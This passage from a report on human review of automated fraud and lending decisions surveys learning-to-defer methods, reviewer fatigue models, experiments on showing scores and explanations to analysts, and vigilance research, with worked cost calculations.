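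4. For each batch, such as a day's referrals, the software lists the probability of a correct decision for every case under every option: approve, refuse, or send to reviewer 1, 2, 3 and so on. A solver then picks one option per case.

The solver's problem in the last step is to maximise

Σ P(correct | case i, option k) × A(i, k)

where A(i, k) is 1 if case i gets option k and 0 otherwise. Each case must get exactly one option, and no reviewer may get more cases than the limit for that day. (The paper prints "arg min" here, but its text describes a maximum.) The limits enter only at this stage, so when someone is ill the firm changes one number and doesn't have to retrain anything.

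Training the two models separately has a similar advantage. Many versions of learning to defer train the classifier together with the referral rule, so the classifier learns to neglect the cases it will probably refer. Leitão and colleagues note that such a system is brittle, because if the analysts become unavailable, it has to decide the cases it did not learn to handle.

DeCCaF handles unequal costs by giving honest cases a weight of λ and frauds a weight of 1 during training. This works for choosing between reviewers on one case, but the batch formula adds up the resulting probabilities as if every case had the same weight. To minimise total cost, it would have to multiply each probability by p + λ(1 − p), the average weight of a case with fraud probability p. With λ = 0.057, this factor is 0.08 for a case with a 2% chance of fraud and 0.53 for one with a 50% chance. As written, the method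 may spend a strong reviewer's time on cases where a wrong decision costs little.

### Tests on simulated analysts

The tests use one million synthetic bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent, generated from anonymised real ones. A first model flags applications for review. Over several months, each flagged application goes to one of nine simulated analysts, chosen at random, which gives about 2,900 past decisions per analyst. To simulate a decision, the program takes the correct answer and flips it with a probability that depends on the application's features, the first model's score and the analyst.

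Alves and colleagues compare DeCCaF with random assignment and with an older method. The older method trains a separate error model for each analyst, then gives each case to the highest-scoring analyst who can still take more cases. In all three methods, the nine analysts and the software each decide about a tenth of the cases. The figures are weighted errors per 100 flagged applications, with a miss counted as 1.

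| Honest applications flagged | False alarms that cost as much as one miss | Software alone | Random assignment | Separate error models | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 18 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 88 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 18 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 3.5 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

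The reported average saving is 8.4%. DeCCaF was significantly better than the alternatives in five of the six scenarios, and the result was inconclusive in the other. The saving ranges from 1% to 19% compared with random assignment, which is closer to what an ordinary queue does.

DeCCaF differs from the separate-models method both in how it estimates errors and in how it assigns the batch, so the comparison can't show which difference produces the saving. In the two scenarios where a miss counts as much as 88 false alarms, the error model ranked the analysts' decisions worse than chance. DeCCaF still saved 15% in one of those scenarios, perhaps because it chose well which cases to leave to the software.

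A bigger obstacle in practice is that step 1 requires the true outcome of each application. The synthetic data include it for every application, but because of the selective labels problem, a bank has it only for the applications it approved. The data for its error model would therefore include many of a reviewer's misses and almost none of the false alarms. Leitão and colleagues mention a partial solution, which is to compare reviewers by how much they refuse and how much fraud they let through, since a bank can observe both. If two analysts receive random cases, and one refuses fewer applications and also lets less fraud through, that analyst is better, even though nobody knows how many of the refusals were mistakes.

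### FiFAR, where random assignment won

*FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023), an earlier project by many of the same people, gave a less encouraging result. The project produced a dataset for testing methods of this kind. It contains the same sort of synthetic account applications, the decisions of 50 simulated analysts, and tables of how many cases each analyst can take per batch. In some of the tables, half the team is absent. The analysts fall into four groups: a standard group, one that refuses too many older customers, one that mostly follows the model's score, and one that looks at only a few features.

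With analysts from all four groups on the team, random assignment beat both methods that predicted individual errors, in all 16 settings. In the first setting, the total cost was 753 with random assignment, 780 with either prediction method and 918 with the software alone. The prediction methods reduced false alarms but also caught less fraud than random assignment. One of them minimized the expected cost, λ × P(false alarm) + P(miss), across the whole batch, so it didn't have the weighting problem in DeCCaF's formula. The suggested explanation is that the training data contained too few frauds to predict which analysts would miss them.

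When the whole team came from a single group, the batch method beat random assignment for every group except the standard one. The other groups are easier to predict, since each has one dominant habit or relies on few features. A firm can't choose how predictable its analysts are, so it should test any such system against random assignment on its own queue before relying on it. The test takes little extra work, because the firm probably assigns cases almost at random already.

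### Methods that learn while the queue is running

DeCCaF and FiFAR learn reviewers' abilities once, from old records. These estimates go out of date as people improve, new staff arrive and fraudsters change their methods. Work published in 2026 mostly tries to remove this limitation. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) estimates what each person or model is good at as the work proceeds, while limiting each one's long-run share. Such a method has to keep giving reviewers some cases that currently look better suited to a colleague, or it could not detect when reviewers improve. This causes some extra errors, which in fraud detection will include missed fraud.

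*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a language model that can refer cases to human experts. The referral rule learns from the experts' feedback, which arrives late and only for the cases it referred, and the cost of a referral depends on how busy the experts are. These conditions are closer to a real fraud queue than DeCCaF's setting, where the training data are complete. In *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, Pearson, Alves and colleagues argue that no single referral rule is reliable when the data shift, and propose switching between rules according to how uncertain the models are.

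### Reviewers who tire

A daily limit like DeCCaF's treats a reviewer as equally accurate on every case up to the limit. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, drop this assumption. In their method, FALCON, accuracy depends on n, the number of cases the person has already decided in the session:

- during a warm-up, up to case n₁: accuracy = start + (peak − start) × (n/n₁)²
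- after that: accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(k(n − n₂)))

Here n₂ is the point at which accuracy has fallen halfway from its peak to its floor, and k sets how steep the fall is. In one of the paper's examples, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and has a floor of 70%. For a session of 200 cases, the formula gives a peak at case 10, then 98% at case 50, 85% at case 75 and 72% at case 100. Only referred cases add to n. The reviewer does not recover within a session, and n returns to zero for the next one.

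Under this assumption, each referral lowers the reviewer's accuracy on later cases, so the software can't judge cases one at a time. FALCON maximises the expected number of correct decisions over the whole session while keeping the number of referrals between a lower and an upper limit. It learns by trial and error in simulation. If it refers too many cases, training raises a penalty on referrals, and if it refers too few, a second penalty encourages more. Training covers many randomly drawn fatigue curves, so when deployed the software needs only the count n, not a measured curve for each reviewer.

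Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on everyday pictures, slides of colon tissue, microscope images of mouse bone and photographs sorted by emotion, but not on financial data. FALCON was the most accurate method on all four datasets, by 0.9 to 3 percentage points averaged over every possible split between software and person. On the everyday pictures, with every method trained on the relevant fatigue pattern, it led the best competitor by 0.8 points when people hardly tired, 3.8 when they tired normally and 5 when they tired rapidly.

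When people hardly tired, dividing the work between the software and a person had no advantage over giving all of it to one of them. With normal or rapid fatigue, dividing the work did better than either alone. Some of this advantage comes from the design of the simulation. The simulated person's accuracy depends only on n, so a fresh person is just as good on images that confuse the software as on any others, and saving the person for those images improves the results.

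All the people in these tests were simulated. One test took its fatigue curve from real radiologists, whose rate of correctly recalling patients fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms, but applied it to simulated decisions about colon slides. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that every case adds the same fatigue in their model. For a compliance team, a two-minute check would then add as much fatigue as an hour's investigation. FALCON also counts all errors equally, which a fraud team couldn't accept.

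### When more referrals let more errors through

A model simple enough to solve by hand also has an optimum between too little and too much referral. Suppose 200 cases arrive in a day. The software's chance of error is 50% on the case it is least sure of and falls linearly to zero on the case it is most sure of. One reviewer takes the least certain cases, with a chance of error that starts at 5% and rises by 0.2 percentage points with each case.

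| Cases referred | Software's errors | Reviewer's errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 50 | 28 | 5 | 33 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 15 | 27.5 |
| 150 | 3 | 30 | 33 |
| 180 | 0.5 | 41 | 42 |
| 200 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The best number of cases to refer is 100, where the software's chance of error on the next case and the tired reviewer's are both 25%. A firm that had measured its reviewers only when they were fresh would expect a 5% error rate all day. It would refer 180 cases and expect 9.5 errors, but get about 42. The reviewer's average error rate over the day is also misleading. At 100 referrals it is 15%, well below the software's 25%, so the 101st case looks worth referring. But a case added in the morning leaves the reviewer more tired for every case after it, and the average doesn't account for the extra errors this causes.

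If unreferred cases are approved automatically, referring more cases lets more fraud through only when reviewers get worse at the cases they were already getting, and miss more additional frauds there than they catch among the extra cases. Even an exhausted reviewer who catches half the frauds in the extra cases stops some that would otherwise have gone through. The number of frauds stopped is the number of frauds in the queue times the catch rate. The invented payment company from the first section stops 400 frauds a day, 80% of the 500 among its 5,000 referrals. If it lowers the threshold to get 10,000 referrals with 650 frauds but hires nobody, it stops fewer frauds than before once the catch rate falls below 400/650, or about 62%.

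DeCCaF, FiFAR and FALCON all simulate the reviewers, so they can't show whether real reviewers' performance falls that far. Comparing busy days with quiet ones is also a poor test, because an attack brings more cases and probably harder ones, and either change could lower the catch rate. Later sections look for evidence in experiments and operating records.

A better test would randomly assign each reviewer a light or heavy load each day and compare how many seeded frauds they catch under each. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%, the company would need about 290 seeded frauds under each load, and somewhat more if reviewers differ a lot. Over ten working days, that is 58 a day across both loads, in a queue of 5,000. Placing seeded frauds both early and late in the shift would help to separate the effects of haste and tiredness, because haste lowers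 the catch rate from the first case, while tiredness lowers it only later. The company would also need to seed honest cases to measure wrongful refusals, because a reviewer could catch every fraud by refusing every case.

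## Experiments on what reviewers are shown and how far they may change the result

We have assumed so far that reviewers at the invented payment company catch 80% of the frauds they see, or 400 of the 500 in the daily queue. In two experiments with real payments, professional fraud analysts caught between 25% and 49%, depending partly on what they were shown on screen. At 49%, the company would stop 245 frauds a day.

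### Two experiments with the same fraud analysts

Both experiments used past payments from one online retailer and the same three analysts, who were the retailer's entire in-house fraud team. All the payments came from the review band, so the retailer's model had not clearly classed them as fraudulent or legitimate.

In the first experiment, Jesus and colleagues gave the analysts 1,300 payments in three stages. For the first 200, the screen showed only the data, such as addresses, email and card history. For the next 200, it also showed the model's score. For the remaining 900, it added an explanation, a list of the six facts that had changed the score most. Facts that raised the score were in red and facts that lowered it in green. Three methods produced the lists, for 300 payments each:

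- LIME makes many small changes to the payment's data and fits a simple model to the way the score responds.
- SHAP divides the score among the facts by averaging the difference each one makes when combined with others.
- TreeInterpreter follows the payment through the model's decision trees and records how the estimate changes at each branch.

The researchers knew the true outcomes and chose the sample so that half of the payments were fraudulent.

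| On the screen | Frauds caught | Honest payments refused | Correct decisions | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 36% | 16% | 62% | 60 |
| Data and score | 25% | 20% | 51% | 45 |
| Data, score and LIME | 27% | 10% | 59% | 50 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 31% | 12% | 60% | 46 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 26% | 13% | 57% | 43 |

The score made the analysts about 25% faster, but they were right only 51% of the time, compared with 50% if they had approved every payment. The drop in accuracy (p = 0.08) is significant only because the study used a 10% threshold.

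Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) ran the second experiment, reported in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*. Some of them had worked on the first experiment, and they tried to bring the task closer to the analysts' normal work. They kept the review band's actual fraud rate of 15% and let analysts escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work. Each condition had 500 payments. Two new conditions served as placebos. One showed six facts picked at random, and the other showed irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

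They also replaced accuracy with a measure of cost, the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose:

cost = [Σ (β + δλ)·v over refused honest payments + Σ α·v over approved frauds] / Σ (1 + λ)·v over all honest payments

Here v is the amount of the payment, λ = 3 is the customer's expected future business as a multiple of this purchase, β = 0.5 is the chance that a refusal loses the sale, and δ = 0.1 is the chance that it loses the customer. An approved fraud costs α = 3 times its amount. The paper prints −3, but the formula needs a positive number. Refusing an honest $100 order therefore costs $80, and approving a fraudulent one costs $300. The figures are estimates, partly from the analysts.

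| On the screen | Frauds caught | Honest payments refused | Correct decisions | Escalated | Seconds per payment | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 49% | 19% | 77% | 5.9% | 79 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 49% | 12% | 82% | 2.2% | 51 | 8.9% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 38% | 11% | 82% | 3.2% | 67 | 9.7% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 41% | 12% | 81% | 2.8% | 66 | 10.0% |
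| Data, score and LIME | 39% | 8% | 83% | 2.6% | 58 | 11.6% |
| Data, score and random facts | 39% | 10% | 83% | 1.2% | 56 | 9.0% |
| Data, score and irrelevant facts | 30% | 10% | 81% | 1.6% | 62 | 9.7% |

Accuracy is a poor measure here too. Approving every payment would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. But if all payments were the same size, this would have lost about 13% of revenue, more than the analysts lost in any condition. The LIME condition had the highest accuracy and the highest cost, although the differences in cost were too small to be statistically reliable.

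### What the score changed

The score lowered accuracy in the first experiment and raised it in the second. The different fraud rates explain only part of this. At the first experiment's error rates, analysts with data only would be right 77% of the time in a queue with 15% fraud, the same as in the second experiment. Analysts with the score would be right 72% of the time, but in the second experiment they were right 82% of the time. The analysts evidently used the score better in the second experiment.

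One possible reason is that the model was trained for the real queue. In a sample that is half fraud, a payment is far more likely to be fraudulent than one with the same score in the real queue. An analyst who trusts the score will therefore approve too many frauds. This would explain why the analysts caught fewer frauds in the first experiment, but not why they also refused more honest customers. With only 200 payments in the condition, some of the effect may have been chance.

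Most of the 28 seconds saved per payment in the second experiment came from fewer escalations. The figures include ten minutes for every escalated payment, and escalations fell from 5.9% to 2.2%, which accounts for 22 of the 28 seconds. The analysts' own decisions were only about 6 seconds faster. In a queue of 5,000 payments a day, the score would save about 8 hours of ordinary review and 31 hours of senior analysts' time. These savings are uncertain, because in both experiments the analysts reviewed the payments without a score first and may simply have got faster with practice.

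The second experiment is the better guide for a firm deciding whether to display the score, because its fraud rate and choices match those of the real queue. It suggests that the score saves some time and reduces false alarms but doesn't help analysts catch more fraud. Amarasinghe and colleagues think the model picks up much the same signals as the analysts do, so the score adds little to what they would have worked out themselves.

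### What the explanations changed

In the first experiment, explanations seemed to undo some of the harm done by showing reviewers the score, raising accuracy from 51% to between 57% and 60%. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe this gain as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that it was not. In the second experiment, the score did no harm that explanations could undo. The explanations didn't reduce the revenue lost, and they added 6 to 16 seconds per payment. Lists of random facts did about as well as the real explanations.

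Neither experiment shows that explanations improve decisions once the analyst has the score, so the two agree more than they seem to. The second also shows that a firm can't judge an explanation by comparing it with no explanation. Without the placebo lists, a change caused by having something extra to read could have been mistaken for a benefit of the explanation.

Explanations may lead analysts to miss more fraud as well as slow them down. The analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone, but between 30% and 41% with each kind of list, real or placebo. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the experiment could reliably detect only a drop of about 20 percentage points or more. The drop to 30% with irrelevant facts was about that large, and a rough calculation suggests that it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the placebo conditions came last, and the analysts may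 have become more lenient over time for other reasons. They also refused fewer honest payments, which helps to explain why the overall cost hardly changed.

The analysts' confidence was a poor guide to the value of the explanations. They said they were sure of 12% of their decisions with data only, 24% with the score, and between 27% and 36% with real explanations, but the explanations did not make them escalate fewer payments. When the explanations were random or irrelevant, the analysts noticed and rated the information much lower, but they didn't escalate more payments. A firm that chose its display by what reviewers liked would probably have chosen one with explanations.

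Amarasinghe and colleagues interviewed all three analysts afterwards. One said the explanations could point to parts of the data worth checking, if they consistently made sense. Another stopped using them when they didn't make sense, and so worked faster. The third read each one carefully and checked it against the data, but expected to speed up after learning to trust them. The analysts wanted explanations that were easy to verify, showed how the reasons matched the team's past decisions, and came with a record of their past accuracy. One asked for all the important information in a single window, to avoid scrolling.

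Some distrust was reasonable. Jesus and colleagues compared the lists for the same payments and found that SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared about three of their six facts, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared fewer than two. LIME put the same fact on 90% of its lists. The reasons an analyst sees for a score can therefore depend heavily on which method the firm uses.

The interviews also point to differences between the experiment and ordinary work. One analyst found the experiment much less stressful because there were far fewer payments to review in the time available. At work, managers change the priorities with the season, and analysts regularly hear which cases they got wrong. They might learn from this feedback to use explanations better, but a short experiment can't show whether they do.

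### Explanations in loan decisions

Two field experiments on loans found more benefit from explanations. *1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) reports an experiment at a large Asian microloan company that varied how much information human evaluators received and whether the machine's recommendation came with an explanation. Evaluators given only more information or only an explanation did not improve on the machine's decisions. Those given both significantly reduced the default rate and narrowed the gap between men and women. Lu and Zhang's analysis suggests that the combination made evaluators rethink the case and connect new facts with others they had overlooked.

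*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) used a similar design, giving evaluators limited or rich information, with or without the algorithm's rationale. Evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either alone. Evaluators were most useful when the algorithm contradicted itself, because the contradiction helped them disagree with it at the right time. In an invented example, the algorithm recommends refusing a loan although most of the reasons it lists favour the applicant.

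In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explains that the rationale hardly changed how often evaluators overrode the algorithm, but it made their overrides more selective. Wrongful refusals fell without a significant increase in bad loans. A bank could not calculate the fall in wrongful refusals from its ordinary records because of the selective labels problem.

Lu also says that too much disagreement made decisions worse. A simple calculation shows how selective reviewers have to be. If a wrongful refusal and a wrongful approval cost the same, overriding a certain kind of recommendation helps only if more than half of those recommendations are wrong. With the costs from the second fraud experiment, the limits are very different:

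- An analyst who refuses a payment that the software would approve needs to be right only about 21% of the time, because a fraud costs so much more than a lost sale.
- An analyst who approves a payment that the software would refuse needs to be right about 79% of the time.

A firm that sets one target for the override rate therefore treats two different actions as the same. It should at least count overrides in each direction separately and check how many were correct.

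The loan and fraud results may differ because the reviewers had different evidence available. A loan evaluator with a detailed file can compare the algorithm's reasons with facts that might contradict them. The fraud analysts saw explanations of uncertain scores, since every payment came from the review band. The lists also repeated facts that were often already on the screen. This explanation is a guess, as no experiment here varied the amount of evidence in both kinds of work. The two loan studies also share two authors, so a replication by another team would help.

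### Asking for a judgement before showing the score

A reviewer who sees the score first may look mainly for reasons to agree with it. One way to prevent this is to ask for the reviewer's own judgement, then show the score and allow a second answer.

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested this with 732 online participants, who were ordinary members of the public. Each participant read descriptions of 40 past loans and estimated the chance of default, in steps of 10%. Each estimate earned a score of 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. Green and Chen divided the participants into six groups, and the average scores they report include these:

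| Who decides, and with what | Average score |
|---|---|
| People without the software's prediction | 0.757 |
| People who see the prediction, then the outcome after each answer | 0.779 |
| People who see the prediction | 0.802 |
| People who answer first, then see the prediction and answer again | 0.813 |
| Software alone | 0.823 |

People did better when they answered before seeing the software's prediction than when they saw it immediately. The difference was statistically significant but small, about the same as making the software 1.35% more accurate.

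Three-quarters of the improvement over unaided people was already present in participants' first answers, which they gave before seeing the prediction for that loan. These answers averaged 0.799, apparently because participants had learned how to judge loans from the predictions on earlier ones. A firm would therefore have reason to use the method in training as well as in the queue.

Of the other two groups, one got a form already filled in with the software's prediction, and the other saw the prediction with an explanation. Neither was significantly more accurate than the group that saw only the prediction. Telling people the outcome after each answer made them less accurate, because many began to answer 0% or 100%, as if they had to guess what would happen. Immediate feedback on single cases may therefore be less useful than the periodic performance feedback that the fraud analysts get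 at work.

Green and Chen also measured how strongly the prediction influenced people:

influence = (final answer − first answer) / (software's prediction − first answer)

If a reviewer first says 20%, sees a prediction of 60% and settles on 30%, the influence is 0.25, because the reviewer moved 10 of the 40 points toward the prediction. Good reviewers would be influenced more when the software is right. In the loan task, only the group shown explanations followed this pattern. In a parallel task about whether criminal defendants would break the terms of their release, showing explanations had the opposite effect, so the result is too inconsistent to rely on.

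The participants weren't good at this task. About 26% of the loans ended in default, and someone who answered 30% every time without reading anything would have scored 0.806, better than the group that saw the prediction and only slightly worse than the group that answered first. Professional loan officers lose more by giving up a considered first judgement, so the benefit of answering first could be larger for them, or they might already form a judgement before looking at the score.

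Asking reviewers to answer twice also takes time. A firm could limit this by asking for a first judgement, before the score is shown, in a random tenth of its cases. It could still estimate how often reviewers change their minds after seeing the score and, once outcomes are known, whether they changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Ordinary records contain only the final decision, so the firm cannot tell from them whether a reviewer who agreed with the software had thought carefully about the case.

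### Summaries, source documents and missing evidence

None of these experiments tested a case summary written by a language model, links from a summary to the source documents, or a notice that some evidence is missing. A firm that adds any of these features to its review screen has to infer their effects from related findings.

A summary selects facts from the file, as the explanations did when they picked six out of 111. Analysts could tell that some of those lists were useless, but recognising this did not improve their decisions. People may be worse at spotting a faulty summary, because a fluent paragraph can look complete even when it omits an important fact. Summaries could also raise confidence without improving accuracy, as the explanations did.

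The interviews give some support for linking statements to their sources, since the analysts wanted explanations they could verify easily. Links would probably save time for the analyst who checked every explanation, but the one who had stopped reading them would probably not use the links.

A notice of missing evidence might also help reviewers decide where to look for more information. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* studied loan officers at work and found that they can process only a few of the useful figures in a file and concentrate on striking ones, such as a large jump in cash flow. A machine-learning model used the figures much better, but the officers treated striking figures as red flags and used them to decide where to gather information the model didn't have. A notice that a bank statement is missing could serve the same purpose. A summary that describes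 cash flow as "stable on average" could hide the jump that would have prompted a phone call.

The firm could test these displays fairly simply by assigning each case at random to one of four screens: the file alone, the file with a summary, the same summary with links, or the linked summary with a list of missing documents. It would plant errors in some of the summaries, such as a wrong income or an omitted default, and record whether reviewers opened the source. It would have to report results for sound and faulty summaries separately, because an average over all cases would mostly reflect the sound ones.

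Suppose reviewers decide 80% of cases correctly from the file alone, 84% with a sound summary and 50% with a faulty one. The summary then improves decisions overall only if fewer than about 12% of summaries are faulty (4 ÷ 34). If links raised accuracy with a faulty summary from 50% to 70%, the limit would be 29%. Reviewers might also stop looking for rare faults, which the next section covers.

### Letting people change the result

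Firms often let employees adjust automated decisions, hoping they will correct the worst mistakes. Sele and Chugunova tested this with 292 students at ETH Zurich, and summarise the results in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*. The students predicted how well other people had done in a mathematics test. They could take advice from a statistical model or almost identical advice from people.

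When students had to accept the advice unchanged, 66% preferred the model. Being allowed to adjust it raised that share by 7 percentage points and made them more confident, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust advice with a large error than advice with a small one, and changed it less when they did, so the right to adjust did not protect against the model's worst mistakes. The students had only short profiles and no professional experience, so a loan officer who can phone the applicant may well do better.

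Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran an experiment with real lenders who make monthly credit decisions using scores from an outside company. Working with that company, they gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders a slider on the scoring platform to adjust the scores using their own judgement.

In *Technology is changing lending*, a discussion of the published experiment, Sutherland (2021) reports that lenders with the slider departed from the recommended credit line, and that these departures were followed by larger falls in late payment and bigger orders from customers. Sutherland points out that the additional departures were concentrated among newer customers, about whom lenders had had less time to learn. They also appeared larger for publicly listed companies than for private ones, even though public information about listed companies is usually easier to find.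 Both patterns seem to count against the obvious interpretation of the results, that lenders know things about their customers that the model doesn't.

He suggests that the slider may have worked by drawing attention to the decision. If so, a firm designing a queue might get the same benefit from a question such as "Is there anything unusual about this customer?" If the benefit came from lenders' private knowledge instead, lenders need the power to change the result. A third group of lenders with a prompt but no slider would help to separate the two explanations, much as the placebo lists did in the fraud experiment.

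Giving professionals the final decision did not remove discrimination in the largest of these experiments on oversight. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Half chose borrowers and half chose employees, each from 12 pairs of applicants.

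The applicants were members of the public who had taken part earlier. In the lending version, each had received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and could return any amount. The banking professionals earned whatever one of their chosen applicants had returned, so they had a reason to choose well.

Some professionals decided alone. Others saw recommendations from a "generic" system, which used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, or from a "fair" one, which ignored both. The screen showed a grade for each of the applicant's characteristics and an overall grade. Participants knew which system they had, and those with the generic one had read that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They followed the two systems equally often, but not very often. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55%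 of the time.

The recommendations still changed who was chosen:

| System | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| None | Women favoured | Germans favoured |
| Fair | No clear preference | Bias not reduced |
| Generic | Men favoured | Germans favoured over Italians |

Most participants would have earned more by always following the recommendations. They overrode them so often that they earned no more with either system than participants who had no system, and their overrides did not prevent discrimination. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough.

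Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, and say that participants overrode the fair system to suit their own preferences. Their data support only part of this. Participants' stated preferences affected their choices, but by the same amount whether they had the fair system, the generic one or none. The system also influenced their choices, independently of those preferences.

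The experiment didn't test the simpler option of hiding gender and nationality from participants. Both stayed on the screen even when the system ignored them, so participants could still use them in their decisions. A lender that doesn't need these facts at the point of decision could hide them from reviewers, although a name or an address may still reveal them.

In interviews, 13 of the professionals described themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They were happier to let software analyse data than to let it judge an applicant's softer qualities. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right, neither of which an override button provides.

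### People and software on the same kind of loan

A randomised comparison of human and automated underwriting is relevant to which cases people should decide at all. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2020) studied a lender that finances cars bought from dealers. From 2012, the lender randomly chose whether a human underwriter or a machine would assess each application and set the terms. This produced about 140,000 loans to borrowers with weak credit records.

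*Rise of the Machines*, the published version, reports that machine-underwritten loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than human-underwritten loans. People and machines did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. Human underwriters did much worse on riskier and more complex loans, while the machine's results stayed fairly stable.

The underwriting experiment raises a problem for the usual review queue, which leaves easy cases to the software and sends difficult ones to people. If people are worst at risky and complex cases, referring those cases to them could raise losses. But the underwriters made the decisions themselves instead of reviewing a machine's recommendations. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, people improved the results by correcting a small number of the algorithm's errors. The underwriting experiment also compares loans by risk and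 complexity, not by the model's uncertainty, and a model can be confident about a complex case.

The underwriters' incentives may also explain part of the gap, which was wider at underwriting thresholds where their interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's. A clearer screen would not remove that conflict, so a lender with similar results would also need to look at how it pays and evaluates its underwriters.

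## Experiments on rare errors, repetition and tiredness

The experiments so far gave reviewers a limited number of cases. A working queue goes on all day, most of its cases are good, and the software is usually right about them. Reviewers' mistakes in such a queue can have causes other than fatigue. Psychologists have found at least four separate effects, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

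| Why reviewers make mistakes | What a firm would see |
|---|---|
| They have worked too long without a break | More misses late in a session, fewer after a rest |
| Bad cases are rare | More misses in queues with a low base rate, even early in the session |
| The software is usually right | Misses mainly where the software is wrong |
| The previous decision affects the next one | Different answers to the same case, depending on which case came before |

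One of the experiments below used loan officers. The rest of the evidence comes from outside finance, mostly from radar, airport screening, mammography and laboratory tasks.

### Time on the task

Radar operators in the Second World War began to miss submarines after about 30 minutes on watch. Norman Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. They too detected fewer of these double jumps after the first half-hour, a decline now known as the vigilance decrement.

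A falling catch rate can mean that people have become worse at telling good cases from bad, or that they want more evidence before they raise an alarm. Researchers separate the two with a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The reviewers at the invented payment company catch 80% of frauds and refuse 5% of honest payments, which gives a d′ of 2.49. If their catch rate falls to 70% and d′ stays the same, they refuse only 2.5% of honest payments. The company then misses 50 more frauds a day but turns away 113 fewer honest customers. If they still refuse 5%, d′ has fallen to 2.17, and the company misses the extra frauds without turning away fewer honest customers.

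Klein and Feltmate (2025) review 75 years of this research in *The vigilance decrement* and trace the dispute over which change occurs to 1963. They add another possibility, that observers stop attending for a while and so report neither real signals nor false ones. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but its cause remains unsettled.

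The decline in detection over long sessions is less robust at work. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed the mammograms of 1,069,566 women, examined by 360 experts in the English screening programme. The rate at which experts detected cancer did not change over 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, which for most of them meant over two hours. Their time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. Almost all of the recalls they avoided would have been false alarms.

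The fatigue simulation in an earlier section based its curve on radiologists whose catch rate fell, but these records show no such fall. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also discuss, found a small fall. Over the first 100 cases, correct recalls fell by 5% and false alarms by 19%, so the experts may mainly have become more reluctant to recall women.

The English experts could stop whenever they liked, so the result is weak evidence about people who have to stay at the screen. They also set their own pace, and each mammogram stayed in view until they decided, whereas Mackworth's signal lasted only a moment. Reviewing a payment or a loan file is more like reading a mammogram in both respects. A firm therefore shouldn't assume that its reviewers get worse after half an hour, but it has reason to check whether those who can't choose their own breaks do.

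### Rare bad cases

The evidence for the effect of rarity is stronger. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Some of these misses are slips. As *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains, people who answer "absent" hundreds of times can get into the habit of pressing that button too quickly. Giving reviewers a short period to undo an approval might catch such slips. Rarity also makes people more cautious about raising an alarm. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people who search for rarer targets find fewer of them, raise fewer false alarms and take less time to answer "absent". A newer paper, *Low prevalence targets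 are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), attributes most misses of rare targets to mind wandering, based on an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays.

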